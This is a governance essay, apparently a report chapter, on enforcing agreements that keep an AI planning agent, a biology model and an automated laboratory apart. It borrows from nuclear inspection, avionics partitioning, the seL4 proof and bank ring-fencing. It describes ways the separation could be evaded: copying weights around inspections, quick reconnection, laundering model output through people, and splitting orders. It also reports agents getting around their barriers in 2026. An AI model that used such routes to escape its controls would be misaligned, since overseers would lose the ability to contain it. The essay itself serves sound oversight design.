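The comparison holds best for the physical parts of an AI system. Inspectors can visit the contract laboratory or a large data centre, trace the cables and check that systems meant to be separate are still unconnected. Separate ownership of the biology model and the agent also closely resembles Russia's separate custody of warheads. Operators would also have reasons to shorten their reconnection time, as China and India seem to have had. For example, a company losing customers to a faster rival may come to see a barrier as a handicap.

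Nuclear inspections also come in two types that an AI agreement might need to combine. Panda (2026) distinguishes them in *Trust, but P(verify)*: the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, while rival states check on each other under arms control treaties. Enforcing a rule for companies within a country would resemble the first type, and verifying an agreement between governments would resemble the second. Panda thinks the main obstacles to both have been political and expects the same with AI.

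The comparison is much weaker for models, because they are files. An inspector who counts warheads may notice if one has been moved. Copying a model leaves the original where it was, so even a complete inventory of the institute's computers would show nothing missing.

Software also moves too quickly for an inspection like the one at Menzingen to work. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to cross a link that carries 10 gigabits per second. With 24 hours' notice, an operator could move its biology model off the agent's servers, let the inspectors confirm that it was absent, and copy it back soon after they left. The transfer would involve no trucks that a satellite could photograph. Weights emit nothing comparable to the neutrons from plutonium, and an encrypted file containing a model looks much like any other encrypted file.

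Even the two-site smallpox system depends on the virus being hard to obtain elsewhere. A model's owner can easily copy the weights and store them in any country, so limiting the number of authorised sites would help only if the weights had never left them. For a model that has stayed in one place, barriers are more useful if undoing them takes longer than an inspector takes to arrive. One example is the absence of network hardware that the operator would have to buy and install.

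## Logical separation in aircraft, secure computers and banks

Most barriers between AI components would be logical, and some might combine software with legal rules. Aircraft makers, computer scientists and bank regulators have used such barriers for decades.

### Several aircraft functions on one computer

Older airliners had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot or the flight management system. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) notes that this had the useful side effect of keeping a fault in one function inside that function's computer. But separate computers add weight and use power, so newer aircraft such as the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 run many functions on shared computers. A program that records maintenance data may then use the same processor as one whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

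Regulators judge this software by DO-178C, an industry standard that grades each program by the harm its failure could do. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives, while level D, for minor ones, has 26. If the programs on a shared computer could corrupt one another, all of them would have to meet the highest level that any of them requires. Partitioning prevents this, so each program has to meet only its own level. Manufacturers therefore save money by building good barriers, whereas an AI company would usually lose money by doing so.

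ARINC 653 is the aviation industry's standard for dividing a shared computer into partitions. Each partition gets a fixed area of memory, and the processor's memory hardware blocks access to the rest. Partitions can exchange messages only through ports, and the engineers who assemble the system list every link between ports in a configuration table. An AI agreement could require a similar table, which an inspector could compare with the links the agreement permits.

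The standard divides processor time by a fixed schedule that repeats. Suppose three programs share a processor in a cycle of 50 milliseconds (ms):

| Window | Program | Most time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 ms | Flight control | 12 ms |
| 15–40 ms | Navigation | 20 ms |
| 40–50 ms | Maintenance log | 8 ms |

If a bug traps the maintenance log in an endless loop, a hardware timer interrupts it at 50 ms and the operating system starts flight control on time. Without fixed windows, the loop might have kept the processor indefinitely. But the windows leave at least 10 of every 50 ms unused, and a sensor reading that arrives just after flight control's window closes has to wait 35 ms for the next one.

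### Evidence that the partitions hold

Engineers call partitioning robust if it contains faults as well as separate computers with their own cables would. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the aviation industry, quotes a warning that compliance with the ARINC 653 standard does not assure robust partitioning. The standard describes what the operating system should do, but the supplier still has to show that a particular product does it on particular hardware.

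DO-178C requires the developer to confirm that the partitions keep programs from interfering with one another. The partitioning software must also meet at least the level required of the most critical program it protects, because a flaw in it could disable every partition at once (a common-cause failure). Engineers usually list everything the partitions share, work out how one program could use it to disturb another, and write test programs that try to do so. For example, a test program might try to write outside its own memory or flood a port with messages.

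A second standard, DO-297, covers the shared computer and everything on it. It has separate acceptance steps for the computer with its basic software, for each application, for the combined system, and for the installation in the aircraft. Two further steps cover changes and the reuse of accepted parts. After a change, the developer has to work out which earlier evidence it affects and redo that part.

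These steps partly solve a problem that Rushby (2001) had described a few years earlier in *Modular Certification*. Regulators certified whole aircraft and had no established basis for certifying a component separately from the aircraft it would go into. Under DO-297, a supplier can reuse evidence about a component on another aircraft, but the final approval still applies to the aircraft. A verifier of AI systems could likewise reuse its tests of the biology model but examine the connections again at each company.

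Processors with several cores make separation harder because they run several programs at once. Even if each program keeps to its own memory and time window, they share the path to main memory and can slow each other down. Suppose flight control has a 15 ms window and normally needs 12 ms, including 6 ms waiting for memory. If a program on another core doubles that wait, flight control needs 18 ms and no longer fits its window.

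European regulators in 2022 and US regulators in 2024 issued matching guidance on processor cores slowing each other down. Developers have to identify each way this can happen and show that the delay stays within limits. This takes a lot of testing, partly because chip makers do not publish everything about how their processors share memory.

### Rushby's separation kernel

Designers of military computers had a similar problem with secrets. In the 1970s they tried to build security kernels, each a trusted core that would enforce one secrecy policy on every other program. Rushby (1981) argued in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that these projects ran into difficulties because real systems needed exceptions to the policy.

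The program that runs a printer queue, for example, must read documents at every secrecy level, so it has to operate at the highest one. The policy then forbids it from deleting a low-level file after printing, because that would let a high-level program affect low-level data. Designers therefore exempted the program from the policy, but then somebody had to prove that it behaved well.

The ACCAT Guard, a device that passed messages between a highly secret system and a less secret one, depended on exceptions even more. Messages could travel freely to the more secret side, but a human officer had to approve each one that went the other way. Its builders chose a kernel that allowed messages to travel only to the more secret side, so every approved message had to go through programs exempt from that rule. Verifying those programs took far more resources than planned. An AI agreement could repeat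 the mistake by banning all links between the planning agent and the laboratory and then exempting the orders that a manager approves. It would be simpler to make the manager's approval the only permitted link.

Rushby's alternative starts from an imaginary system in which each program has its own machine and only a few cables connect the machines. A separation kernel then runs all the programs on one real machine, giving each an environment indistinguishable from the one it would have in the imaginary system. The kernel does not need to contain the secrecy policy. If some messages need checking, a separate program on one of the permitted links checks them.

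The kernel can therefore be tiny. One that Rushby describes ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and used about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. It gave every program a fixed area of memory and ruled out direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without passing through the processor's memory protection.

Rushby also proposed a way to prove that the listed links are the only ones. Suppose the agent and the laboratory's ordering program share one area of memory, X. The verifier removes this link by replacing X with two separate areas, X1 for the agent and X2 for the ordering program. If the verifier can then prove that the two programs are completely isolated, X was the only link between them. This method helps because complete isolation is easier to prove than the absence of every link except one.

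Aircraft and secrecy systems need different kinds of separation, however. On the PDP-11/34, each program kept the processor until it released it, so a faulty program could have stopped the others from running. Rushby regarded that as a reliability problem, not a security one, but it would be unacceptable in an aircraft. Still, DiVito (1998) adapted the security researchers' mathematical methods into a formal model of aircraft partitioning and tried it on three candidate designs.

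### The seL4 proof

seL4, a small operating-system core that can serve as a separation kernel, is the most thoroughly verified system based on these ideas. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved with a proof-checking program that its code behaves exactly as specified. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) extended this to a form of noninterference, meaning here that no program can get information about another except through permitted links.

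The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code that make up the kernel, whereas earlier proofs of this kind had covered only simplified models of one. It also makes a very pessimistic assumption about everything else, which is that all the other programs are malicious and working together. In return, it relies on several conditions:

- The compiler, the hardware, the startup code and about 450 lines of low-level assembly code all work correctly.
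- Whoever sets up the system does so correctly, and the links between partitions never change afterwards.
- Devices do not use DMA, and only the timer can interrupt a running program.
- The machine has a single processor.

The information-flow work took about 51 person-months, on top of roughly 25 person-years for the earlier proof of correctness, and produced 27,756 lines of proof, about three for every line of C. It also uncovered leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For instance, the kernel deletes an object only when the last reference to it is gone, so a program that gave up its own reference might learn whether another program still had one. Murray and colleagues closed this leak by requiring a spare copy of every such reference, stored where no program can delete it.

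The proof barely covers timing. The kernel runs its partitions on a fixed schedule, much as an aircraft computer does, but a program can overrun its window by calling the kernel just before the window ends. The next partition then starts slightly late, and the delay can carry information. Programs can also signal through the processor's cache, a small fast memory they share, because data takes longer to fetch if another program has pushed it out. The proof doesn't rule out either of these covert channels, so other methods are needed to limit them.

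Researchers have since built protection against timing channels into seL4. This protection divides or clears the caches and makes every switch between partitions take the same time. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reports that it works in tests but that the proof is unfinished. The first approach to the proof caused conflicts with existing proofs, and more than 685 remained after the team had fixed some. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the work, says a new approach has removed the main cause of these conflicts.

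Like tests, proofs therefore need checking again after a change, which can take a lot of extra work. Moving to another type of processor also requires new proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in 2026, thirteen years after the original proof for 32-bit ones. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis*, lists verification of the multicore versions as still in progress.

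The kernel's record suggests the effort was worthwhile. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. That is the project's own claim, but the same page also lists small defects in every kind of code the proofs leave out. A serious recent defect, fixed in seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), caused crashes even in verified versions on some 32-bit Arm processors, because the proof had assumed that certain cache operations were safe.

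Size explains much of the difference from ordinary operating systems. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws in it that let an ordinary user take full control of the system.

### What a proof could cover in an AI system

In the example agreement, a small gateway computer running a verified kernel could carry orders from the planning agent to the laboratory. The kernel would let messages across only through a short program that checks for a manager's signature. That program would need its own proof. But nobody would have to understand or trust the agent, because the kernel's proof holds even if the surrounding software is hostile. Orders are short messages, so a slow gateway would hardly matter.

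The servers that run the models are a much harder case. AI chips normally move data by direct memory access (DMA), which the seL4 proof excludes. Extra hardware can restrict what a device reaches by DMA, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists no verified version that accounts for this hardware. The proof therefore does not yet guarantee that two models sharing a server are kept apart.

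Nobody has a comparable proof about what a large neural network has learned. The seL4 proof covers code that people wrote to meet a precise specification. A model's weights come from training, and there is no precise way to specify that the model "cannot help someone make a pathogen". A proof can show where the biology model's answers may go, but not what they contain.

### Ring-fencing in British banks

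Bank regulators separate activities by law inside a single company group, without any hardware or software barrier. After the 2008 financial crisis, the British government wanted to keep investment banking losses from endangering ordinary deposits and payments. A 2013 law required the largest banking groups to move their retail banking into a legally separate company, the ring-fenced bank, by January 2019. The same shareholders could still own both businesses.

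The law originally applied to groups with more than £25 billion of core deposits, which come mainly from individuals and small businesses. A ring-fenced bank can take deposits, lend and make payments. It may not trade securities for its own profit, and it may lend to investment banks only in limited circumstances. It can still use derivatives to protect itself against risks such as changes in interest rates, and it can sell simple derivatives to its customers.

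The ring-fenced bank can do business with the group's investment bank, but it has to treat it like an unrelated company. It must charge market prices and generally limit its exposure to a quarter of its own core capital. It also needs a board with enough independent directors, and it must be able to keep operating if the rest of the group fails.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the ring-fence year-round and can demand internal records. If a banking group undermines the ring-fence, the authority can, with the Treasury's consent, order the group to split completely. Few arms inspectors have had comparable access or power. A government could probably give a domestic AI regulator such access and power, but rival states would be much less willing to give them to each other.

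Ring-fencing has been expensive to set up, and it has changed what banks do with their money. Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott, economists at the Bank of England, found in 2020 that the affected banking groups put more of their retail deposits into mortgages and offered less credit to large companies. Mortgages became cheaper, but the big groups also gained market share, and smaller banks responded to the competition by lending to riskier borrowers. A barrier can therefore move risk to organisations outside it, and an AI agreement that covers only the largest developers might do the same.

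The exceptions have grown since 2019. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, HSBC bought its British subsidiary over a weekend, and the government exempted the subsidiary from the ring-fencing rules so HSBC could fund it. In February 2025 the government raised the deposit threshold to £35 billion, partly because deposits had grown, and exempted most groups that do little trading. Two months later the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK asked the chancellor to abolish the regime, though Barclays did not join them. That July she promised a further review and "meaningful reform".

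Each change had a reasonable justification. The sale to HSBC protected the failed bank's customers, and a retail bank with almost no trading has little to separate. But many sensible exceptions could eventually leave too little of any such fence, as has already happened once in the United States.

### How the Glass-Steagall separation wore away

The US Banking Act of 1933, usually known as Glass-Steagall, separated commercial banks from investment banks more strictly than Britain does now. Under section 20, a bank that belonged to the Federal Reserve System could not share an owner with a company "engaged principally" in underwriting or dealing in securities. Underwriting means buying a company's new shares or bonds to sell them to investors. The law did not define "principally", and most of the later weakening of the separation came from how that word was interpreted.

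In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that a bank's sister company could do some of this otherwise forbidden business if it brought in no more than 5% of the sister company's revenue. The Federal Reserve raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and decided in 1996 to raise it to 25%. Suppose such a company earned $95 million from permitted business, such as trading government bonds. It could then earn the following from the restricted kind:

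| Limit | Restricted revenue allowed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $5.0 million |
| 10% | $10.6 million |
| 25% | $31.7 million |

The allowance grew more than sixfold while section 20 stayed the same. Banks could raise it further by moving their government bond business into the same company, because that increased the total from which the percentage was calculated.

In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, which owned an insurer and a large investment bank. Existing law gave the new company at least two years to sell any businesses it could not keep, but Congress repealed section 20 in 1999. By then the separation had been weakening for twelve years, mostly through public decisions by the regulator responsible for it. An inspector who checked only whether banks obeyed the current rules could have reported full compliance every year.

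Percentage limits in an AI agreement would be just as easy to stretch. Suppose a laboratory could accept up to 5% of its orders from an agent without human approval. With 95 approved orders a month, the laboratory could run five unapproved ones. If it divided the same approved work into 950 smaller orders, it could run fifty unapproved ones.

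## What a binding agreement would have to say

Glass-Steagall weakened largely because the law never defined "principally". An agreement to keep AI components apart would depend on many such words, including "agent", "connected" and "approved". Its drafters would have to define them clearly enough that an inspector could apply them without relying on a regulator's interpretation, which may change from year to year.

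### The nearest draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has published a full draft agreement to borrow from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles, with commentary, to stop the development of AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from inspectors of both countries. The draft also restricts research that would make AI much more capable or help people evade the checks.

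The draft agreement limits training and research, but not the combining of existing systems. Companies may keep running the models they already have, and the draft encourages work on specific applications, including drug discovery and robotics. An operator could therefore connect the planning agent, the biology model and the contract laboratory without violating the agreement, as long as nobody trained a large new model to do so. An agreement on segregation would need its own central rule, but it could copy many of the draft's procedures for declarations, inspections and disputes.

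### Limiting control instead of intelligence

The case for a different central rule appeared in November 2026. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, scores an agent from 0 to 1 on intelligence (I), relevant knowledge (K) and control (C), which means the actions it is able and permitted to take. Its effect on the world is then

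IKC + KC + C

The first term covers discoveries, the second covers known procedures, and the third covers what an agent can do with access alone. If all three scores are 0.5, the total is 0.875. Reducing intelligence to 0 lowers the total to 0.75, and reducing knowledge to 0 lowers it to 0.5. Reducing control to 0 lowers it to 0, because C appears in every term. Luuk chose the formula to express this view, so it illustrates the argument but does not prove it.

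A simulation adds some support. Simulated agents made discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another, and the more intelligent agents were better at picking which to test. When tests were fast, as they are in software, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times sooner than an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible discoveries also needed slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times sooner. But the simulated agents had no way to avoid waiting for authorisation, whereas OpenAI's agents got around their barriers in July 2026.

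Luuk concedes that these limits fail if an agent can bypass a barrier and act before anyone responds. This is most likely in purely digital fields, such as automated money transfers or changes to cloud computers. The remedy is to require a physical step, such as a person turning a key. An agreement would therefore work best for combinations that end in a laboratory or a factory, where the last step takes time and inspectors can visit. Combinations that end in a cyberattack would be much harder to control this way.

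### Four ways to define a forbidden combination

Drafters could describe the same combination in at least four ways:

| Defined by | Possible wording | What an inspector examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | No system may be autonomous, general and highly intelligent | The system as a whole | Experts can disagree about every word |
| Measured capability | No agent that passes a given biology test may order experiments | Test results | Tests become outdated, and a model may do worse than it could |
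| Tool access | No agent that can query a listed biology model may order experiments | Permissions and logs | An administrator can change a permission in seconds |
| Hardware connection | No network path may lead from the model's servers to the laboratory | Cables and network equipment | People can carry information across, and the agent may already know it |

A definition by property, such as Aguirre's three, expresses the purpose of an agreement well, but inspectors would argue over how to apply it. A definition by measured capability comes closer to the danger. Finke (2026) acknowledges this advantage in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* but points out that nobody has a way to specify capability levels that resists deliberate circumvention. States would also disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict.

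Hardware connections are the easiest to define, and the MIRI draft shows how. It requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen of these cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster if any one of these conditions holds:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between the machines that hold them exceeds 25 gigabits per second.
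- A network joins them so that they can work on tasks together.

An inspector can check the first two conditions by looking at a building and reading the ratings on its network equipment. Three servers with eight H100s each count as a cluster if they are in one building, even if no cable joins them. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because ordinary internet connections outside data centres are slower, so the rule would not apply to home users. The third condition covers operators who deliberately stay just under the limit, but to check it, an inspector needs to know something about what the chips are doing.

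This way of writing a definition would suit an agreement on segregation, but the number would not, because an order for an experiment may be 100 characters long and any working link can carry it. Links to the laboratory therefore need a list of permitted connections rather than a bandwidth limit, which is useful mainly for keeping weights in one place. A terabyte of weights crosses a link in about five minutes at 25 gigabits per second, but would take a month under a limit of 3 megabits per second.

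The most practical agreement would probably use all four definitions, for different purposes. Its preamble could name the properties that worry its members, its main rules could restrict tools and connections, and an annex could use test results to define which models the rules cover.

### A sample clause

For the running example, the main rule might read:

1. No operator may build or keep a connection that lets a planning agent place an order with an automated laboratory without approval, if text from a listed biology model can reach that agent.
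2. Approval must come from a named member of the laboratory's staff, who sees the whole order and its stated purpose and signs for that order alone.
3. Text can reach an agent if any chain of links, files or messages leads to it from the model, whoever owns the parts.
4. Operators must register every link to or from these components. The verifier will treat an unregistered link as a breach unless the operator shows that it is harmless.
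5. A planning agent is software that uses an AI model to choose several actions in a row without a person's approval. A listed biology model is any model in Annex A, including copies and modified versions. An automated laboratory is one that can carry out a biological experiment from an electronic order without staff starting each step.

The words "build or keep" forbid the connection itself. If the clause only forbade sending unapproved orders, an operator could keep the whole system ready and break the rule whenever it chose. Paragraph 4 adapts an idea from Scher and colleagues, whose draft presumes that anyone training above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Making the operator explain its links is fair because it knows what they are for.

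A laboratory manager could approve every order without understanding it and still comply with paragraph 2, because the clause can require a signature but can't make the manager read carefully. If the manager signs 300 orders one at a time in an eight-hour shift, each gets 96 seconds, too little to understand a complicated experiment. Drafters could limit how many orders one person may sign in a day. They could also let the verifier slip in harmless test orders that a careful reader would refuse.

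Suppose a scientist asks the biology model questions in March. In June she asks an agent to plan an experiment and explains in her own words what she learned. Under a strict reading of paragraph 3, text from the model has reached the agent through her, so almost every order from anyone who had ever used the model would need approval. But if the paragraph is read more loosely, anyone could avoid the rule by retyping the model's answers. For a short list of hazardous experiments, it would be better to require approval of every order an agent writes, whether or not the idea came from the model. The laboratory would have more orders to approve, but inspectors would not have to trace where each idea came from.

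**The agent that already knows biology.** A company connects its agent to the laboratory without a separate biology model, because the agent's own model learned enough biology in training. The clause does not apply, although the danger is the same. This is the most serious gap of the three. To close it, Annex A would have to cover any model that passes a specified test, including the one inside the agent, and the clause would have to let one model count as two components. The rule would then depend on measured capability after all, at least for deciding which agents it covers.

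### Links that the agreement permits

A permitted link needs rules of its own, or it becomes the way around the forbidden one. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a design based on how institutions already control doctors and financial officers. A doctor can think whatever she likes about a patient, but a pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug only if other bodies confirm that the conditions hold. In the example, a gateway in front of the laboratory could work like this:

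1. The agent declares the exact order it wants to place. The gateway replies with a random reference number and a list of the confirmations it needs.
2. The agent collects these from independent sources. The manager approves the order, a screening service checks any DNA sequences in it, and an identity service confirms who the customer is. Each source signs its confirmation, which includes the reference number and an expiry time.
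3. The gateway checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. It refuses the order unless every confirmation is present and valid.
4. The gateway places the order itself or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

The agent never holds a general password for the laboratory, and it can't reuse an old approval for a new order. A verifier can later recheck any decision from the signed records. But the gateway only checks that a source signed a statement, not that the statement is true, so a stolen key or a careless screening service would undermine it.

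Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that an agent could divide a harmful project into steps that each qualify for approval, and recommends that humans review unusual patterns. The laboratory would therefore have to look at all of a customer's orders together. An agreement might also have to let laboratories compare orders with one another, which their customers would probably dislike.

### Declarations, changes and exceptions

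Verifiers can only check a barrier if they know it exists. Under the MIRI draft, each country has 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, with locations, serial numbers and connections, and must update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and official approval. A register for segregation would list models, tools, laboratories and the links among them, along with the operator's estimate of how quickly it could join the parts. The estimate would be useful even if wrong, because inspectors could test it and ask the operator to explain any difference between the estimate and the result.

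Updates every 90 days would be too slow for links, since an operator could connect and disconnect the agent many times between updates. New links should need approval before anyone creates them. Changes to a model are harder to regulate because developers make them constantly, and any change to the weights could bring back a missing capability. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would let officials approve a set of small changes before a training run starts. An agreement on segregation could do the same for routine security fixes, while a new tool or further training would trigger new tests.

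Researchers would need an exemption, because somebody has to join the forbidden components to find out how dangerous they are. The MIRI draft allows officials to exempt safety evaluations, medical technology and other work they consider safe, although either the United States or China can veto an exemption. An exemption from a segregation rule should name one site and one team, require harmless materials, and expire on a fixed date, so that exemptions do not accumulate as they did in the banking rules.

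Defence is the hardest exception to write. A complete exemption would let a government move the forbidden combination into a military laboratory and continue there. Scher and colleagues instead allow more automatic monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. Another option, based on Podvig and Serrat's proposal for nuclear storage sites, is for inspectors to confirm that a military laboratory has no connection to an outside agent, without learning what the laboratory does. This would not detect an agent running inside the building, so it would help only if inspectors could also rule out large computers there.

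### The timing condition

A barrier can prevent a violation only if somebody can notice and stop an attempt to remove it before the parts work together. This gives a simple condition:

D + R < T

D is the time from the operator's first step towards reconnection until the verifier detects it. R is the time from detection until somebody stops it. T is the reconnection time, also counted from the first step. The three kinds of barrier below differ enormously in T, and the figures are only rough estimates:

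| Barrier | Reconnection time | What could reveal the attempt | Can a response come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission switch | Seconds or minutes | An automatic alert | Only if the response is automatic too |
| Missing network cable | Minutes if spare parts are on site, days or weeks if the operator has to buy and install equipment | Cameras, seals, purchase records | Yes, if the parts are missing and someone watches the site continuously |
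| Model retrained to remove a capability | Hours to months of further training, but minutes if a complete copy is nearby | Unusual use of AI chips | Yes, if restoring the capability really takes weeks and no copy is available |

The condition has to hold for the fastest route to reconnection. Suppose retraining the agent's model to restore its biology capability would take three weeks, attaching an adapter would take two days, and copying the complete version from a neighbouring server would take 13 minutes. The reconnection time is then 13 minutes. A verifier who asked only about retraining would put it at three weeks, which is more than 2,000 times too long.

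Under the MIRI draft, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself. If the accuser then obtains an inspection, the host has another 24 hours to open the site. These steps can take six days, plus the time officials need to decide, so the process can protect only barriers that take longer than about a week to undo.

For faster barriers, the members need to agree on a response in advance. For example, the laboratory's gateway could require a regular signal from a monitoring device at the software company and stop accepting the agent's orders whenever the signal fails. The company would have some false alarms, but it would gain nothing by cutting off the monitor. The response also comes from the laboratory, which the company does not own.

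Some combinations leave inspectors a little more time to prevent harm after the operator has joined the parts, for example when the forbidden system needs three weeks in the laboratory to produce anything dangerous. Digital combinations don't allow this extra time, which is the weakness Luuk concedes.

Scher and colleagues faced a similar choice about chips. If governments destroyed all existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that wanted superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild. Because the chips are useful, they decided to keep them and rely on monitoring to detect a violation early. An agreement on segregation would have to make the same choice for each barrier, either lengthening T or shortening D and R.

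### Inspections, incidents and breaches

Besides regular visits, an agreement needs short-notice inspections for suspected violations. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 of these a year in each country. Once the coalition's council calls for an inspection, officials may watch the site and check people and vehicles as they leave. But the council must approve each inspection unanimously, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. An agreement on segregating AI capabilities would need a rule closer to the Convention's.

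Operators should also have to report any unexpected link themselves within, say, 24 hours, even if it has caused no harm. In the case of the July 2026 break-in, this duty would have applied in May, when one of OpenAI's teams noticed the agents' messages, whereas a duty to report only harm would not have applied until July. Rebuilding the shared service properly in May might have prevented the attack. Employees who report violations need protection too. The MIRI draft cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offers them asylum abroad.

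The response to a breach should depend on its seriousness. Scher and colleagues propose starting with extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort they allow sabotage or military attacks on AI facilities, on the grounds that superintelligence would threaten everyone's survival. Few breaches of a segregation agreement would justify that, and the threat could discourage states from joining. More fitting penalties would strengthen the barrier itself. For instance, an operator who misused a permission switch could be required to use separate hardware instead from then on.

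### Human control of nuclear launch

The closest thing to such an agreement today dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In effect, they ruled out combining an AI system with the authority to launch. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries build on this understanding by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems.

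A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, which called for human control over those systems. About 115 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, and most of the states that would have to change their behaviour did not support this one.

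Neither text provides for declarations or inspections, and "human control" remains undefined. The term could cover both an officer who studies the evidence for an hour and one who has three minutes to confirm a machine's recommendation. The second officer's approval could be a formality, like that of the manager who approves everything, but with far more at stake. The commitment also covers only the final decision, so it does not limit how much AI may shape the warnings and options that reach a president.

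Verification would be very difficult, because no nuclear power is likely to show a rival how its launch orders travel. There is also no obvious treaty to add it to, since New START has ended and no other treaty provides for inspections of American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The commitments still have some value because they give officials in both countries a reason to refuse a proposal for automatic launch. They also show that states can agree to forbid a combination, though not that they would let anyone check compliance.

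### Enforcement by the European Union

Enforcement is much further advanced within the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

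These powers would cover part of a segregation agreement. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and must report serious incidents. But the rules apply mainly to whoever supplies the model, and a customer may create a forbidden combination by connecting several lawful products. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. To enforce the sample clause, European lawmakers would have to prohibit the connection and extend the duties to laboratories.

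Nobody has the Commission's powers in an agreement between states. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations and their trade. An agreement could use these motives by making violations public quickly, with enough evidence to convince countries outside the dispute.

### Revision and exit

AI changes too fast for the agreement's text to stay fixed, but easy revision is how the Glass-Steagall separation eroded. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Larger amendments need the council's unanimous approval, and a conference reviews the whole agreement every three years. For segregation, it would make sense to allow emergency changes only if they make the rules stricter. Anyone who wanted to loosen a barrier would have to use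 the slower process, in public.

Drafters also have to decide when the agreement should end. Finke surveyed eight earlier treaties and treaty systems, from the 1922 limits on battleships to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found that none set criteria for ending once its aim was achieved. Most let a member leave after a notice period, which ranges from three months under the Biological Weapons Convention to two years under the naval treaty. Many also require the departing state to cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. That requirement has not prevented disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not accept it as valid.

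The two proposals for AI differ sharply on exit:

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties on leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters and the equipment to make chips | None specified |

Finke bases the four months on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading AI data centre. If a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up, members should be free to react before it finished building. Finke also worries that states will cheat if they can't leave lawfully. Scher and colleagues care more about preventing a state that leaves from starting a race.

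In a segregation agreement, the length of the notice period matters less than what happens during it. An operator could join the components within minutes of withdrawal, so a short notice period would give other members little time to prepare. Twelve months' notice, with every barrier and inspection still in place, would give them time to negotiate or strengthen their own defences. It would also require less of the departing state than the MIRI draft does, because the state would keep its computers, models and laboratories.

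Nobody can dispute whether a fixed end date has arrived, but Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare. With segregation, they could have a complete system ready to switch on the day the agreement ends. Ending the rules after several years without an incident would be no safer, since the barriers might be the reason nothing had happened. Someone who wanted to keep the agreement in force could also cause an incident deliberately. It would be better to review each forbidden combination separately and allow it only when members have another defence against the harm, such as reliable screening of every DNA order.

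### Objections

Critics could object that segregation makes AI agents slower and less convenient, and therefore less useful. For laboratories, the delay is fairly small. A ten-minute review by a manager adds about 0.3% to the time of an experiment that runs for two days. Labour is a bigger problem, because 300 such reviews a day would take 50 hours, the work of about seven people. Luuk argues that limiting intelligence would be worse, because a weaker model is less useful for everything, while a restriction on control affects only certain actions. That seems right for slow physical work, but it is less convincing for software, where an approval can take far longer than the task. Luuk also expects companies to press for fewer approvals because of the delay.

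Another objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues accept that storing chips centrally and monitoring researchers could help an authoritarian government. They reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They also propose shared international control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them. The comparison with superintelligence does not justify an agreement meant to prevent more ordinary disasters. But such an agreement would need less surveillance, because inspectors would watch laboratories and network links and could leave most researchers alone. The greater danger is that governments exempt themselves and become the only ones allowed to combine the components. To prevent this, the limits on defence exemptions would have to apply equally to the governments that run the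 agreement.

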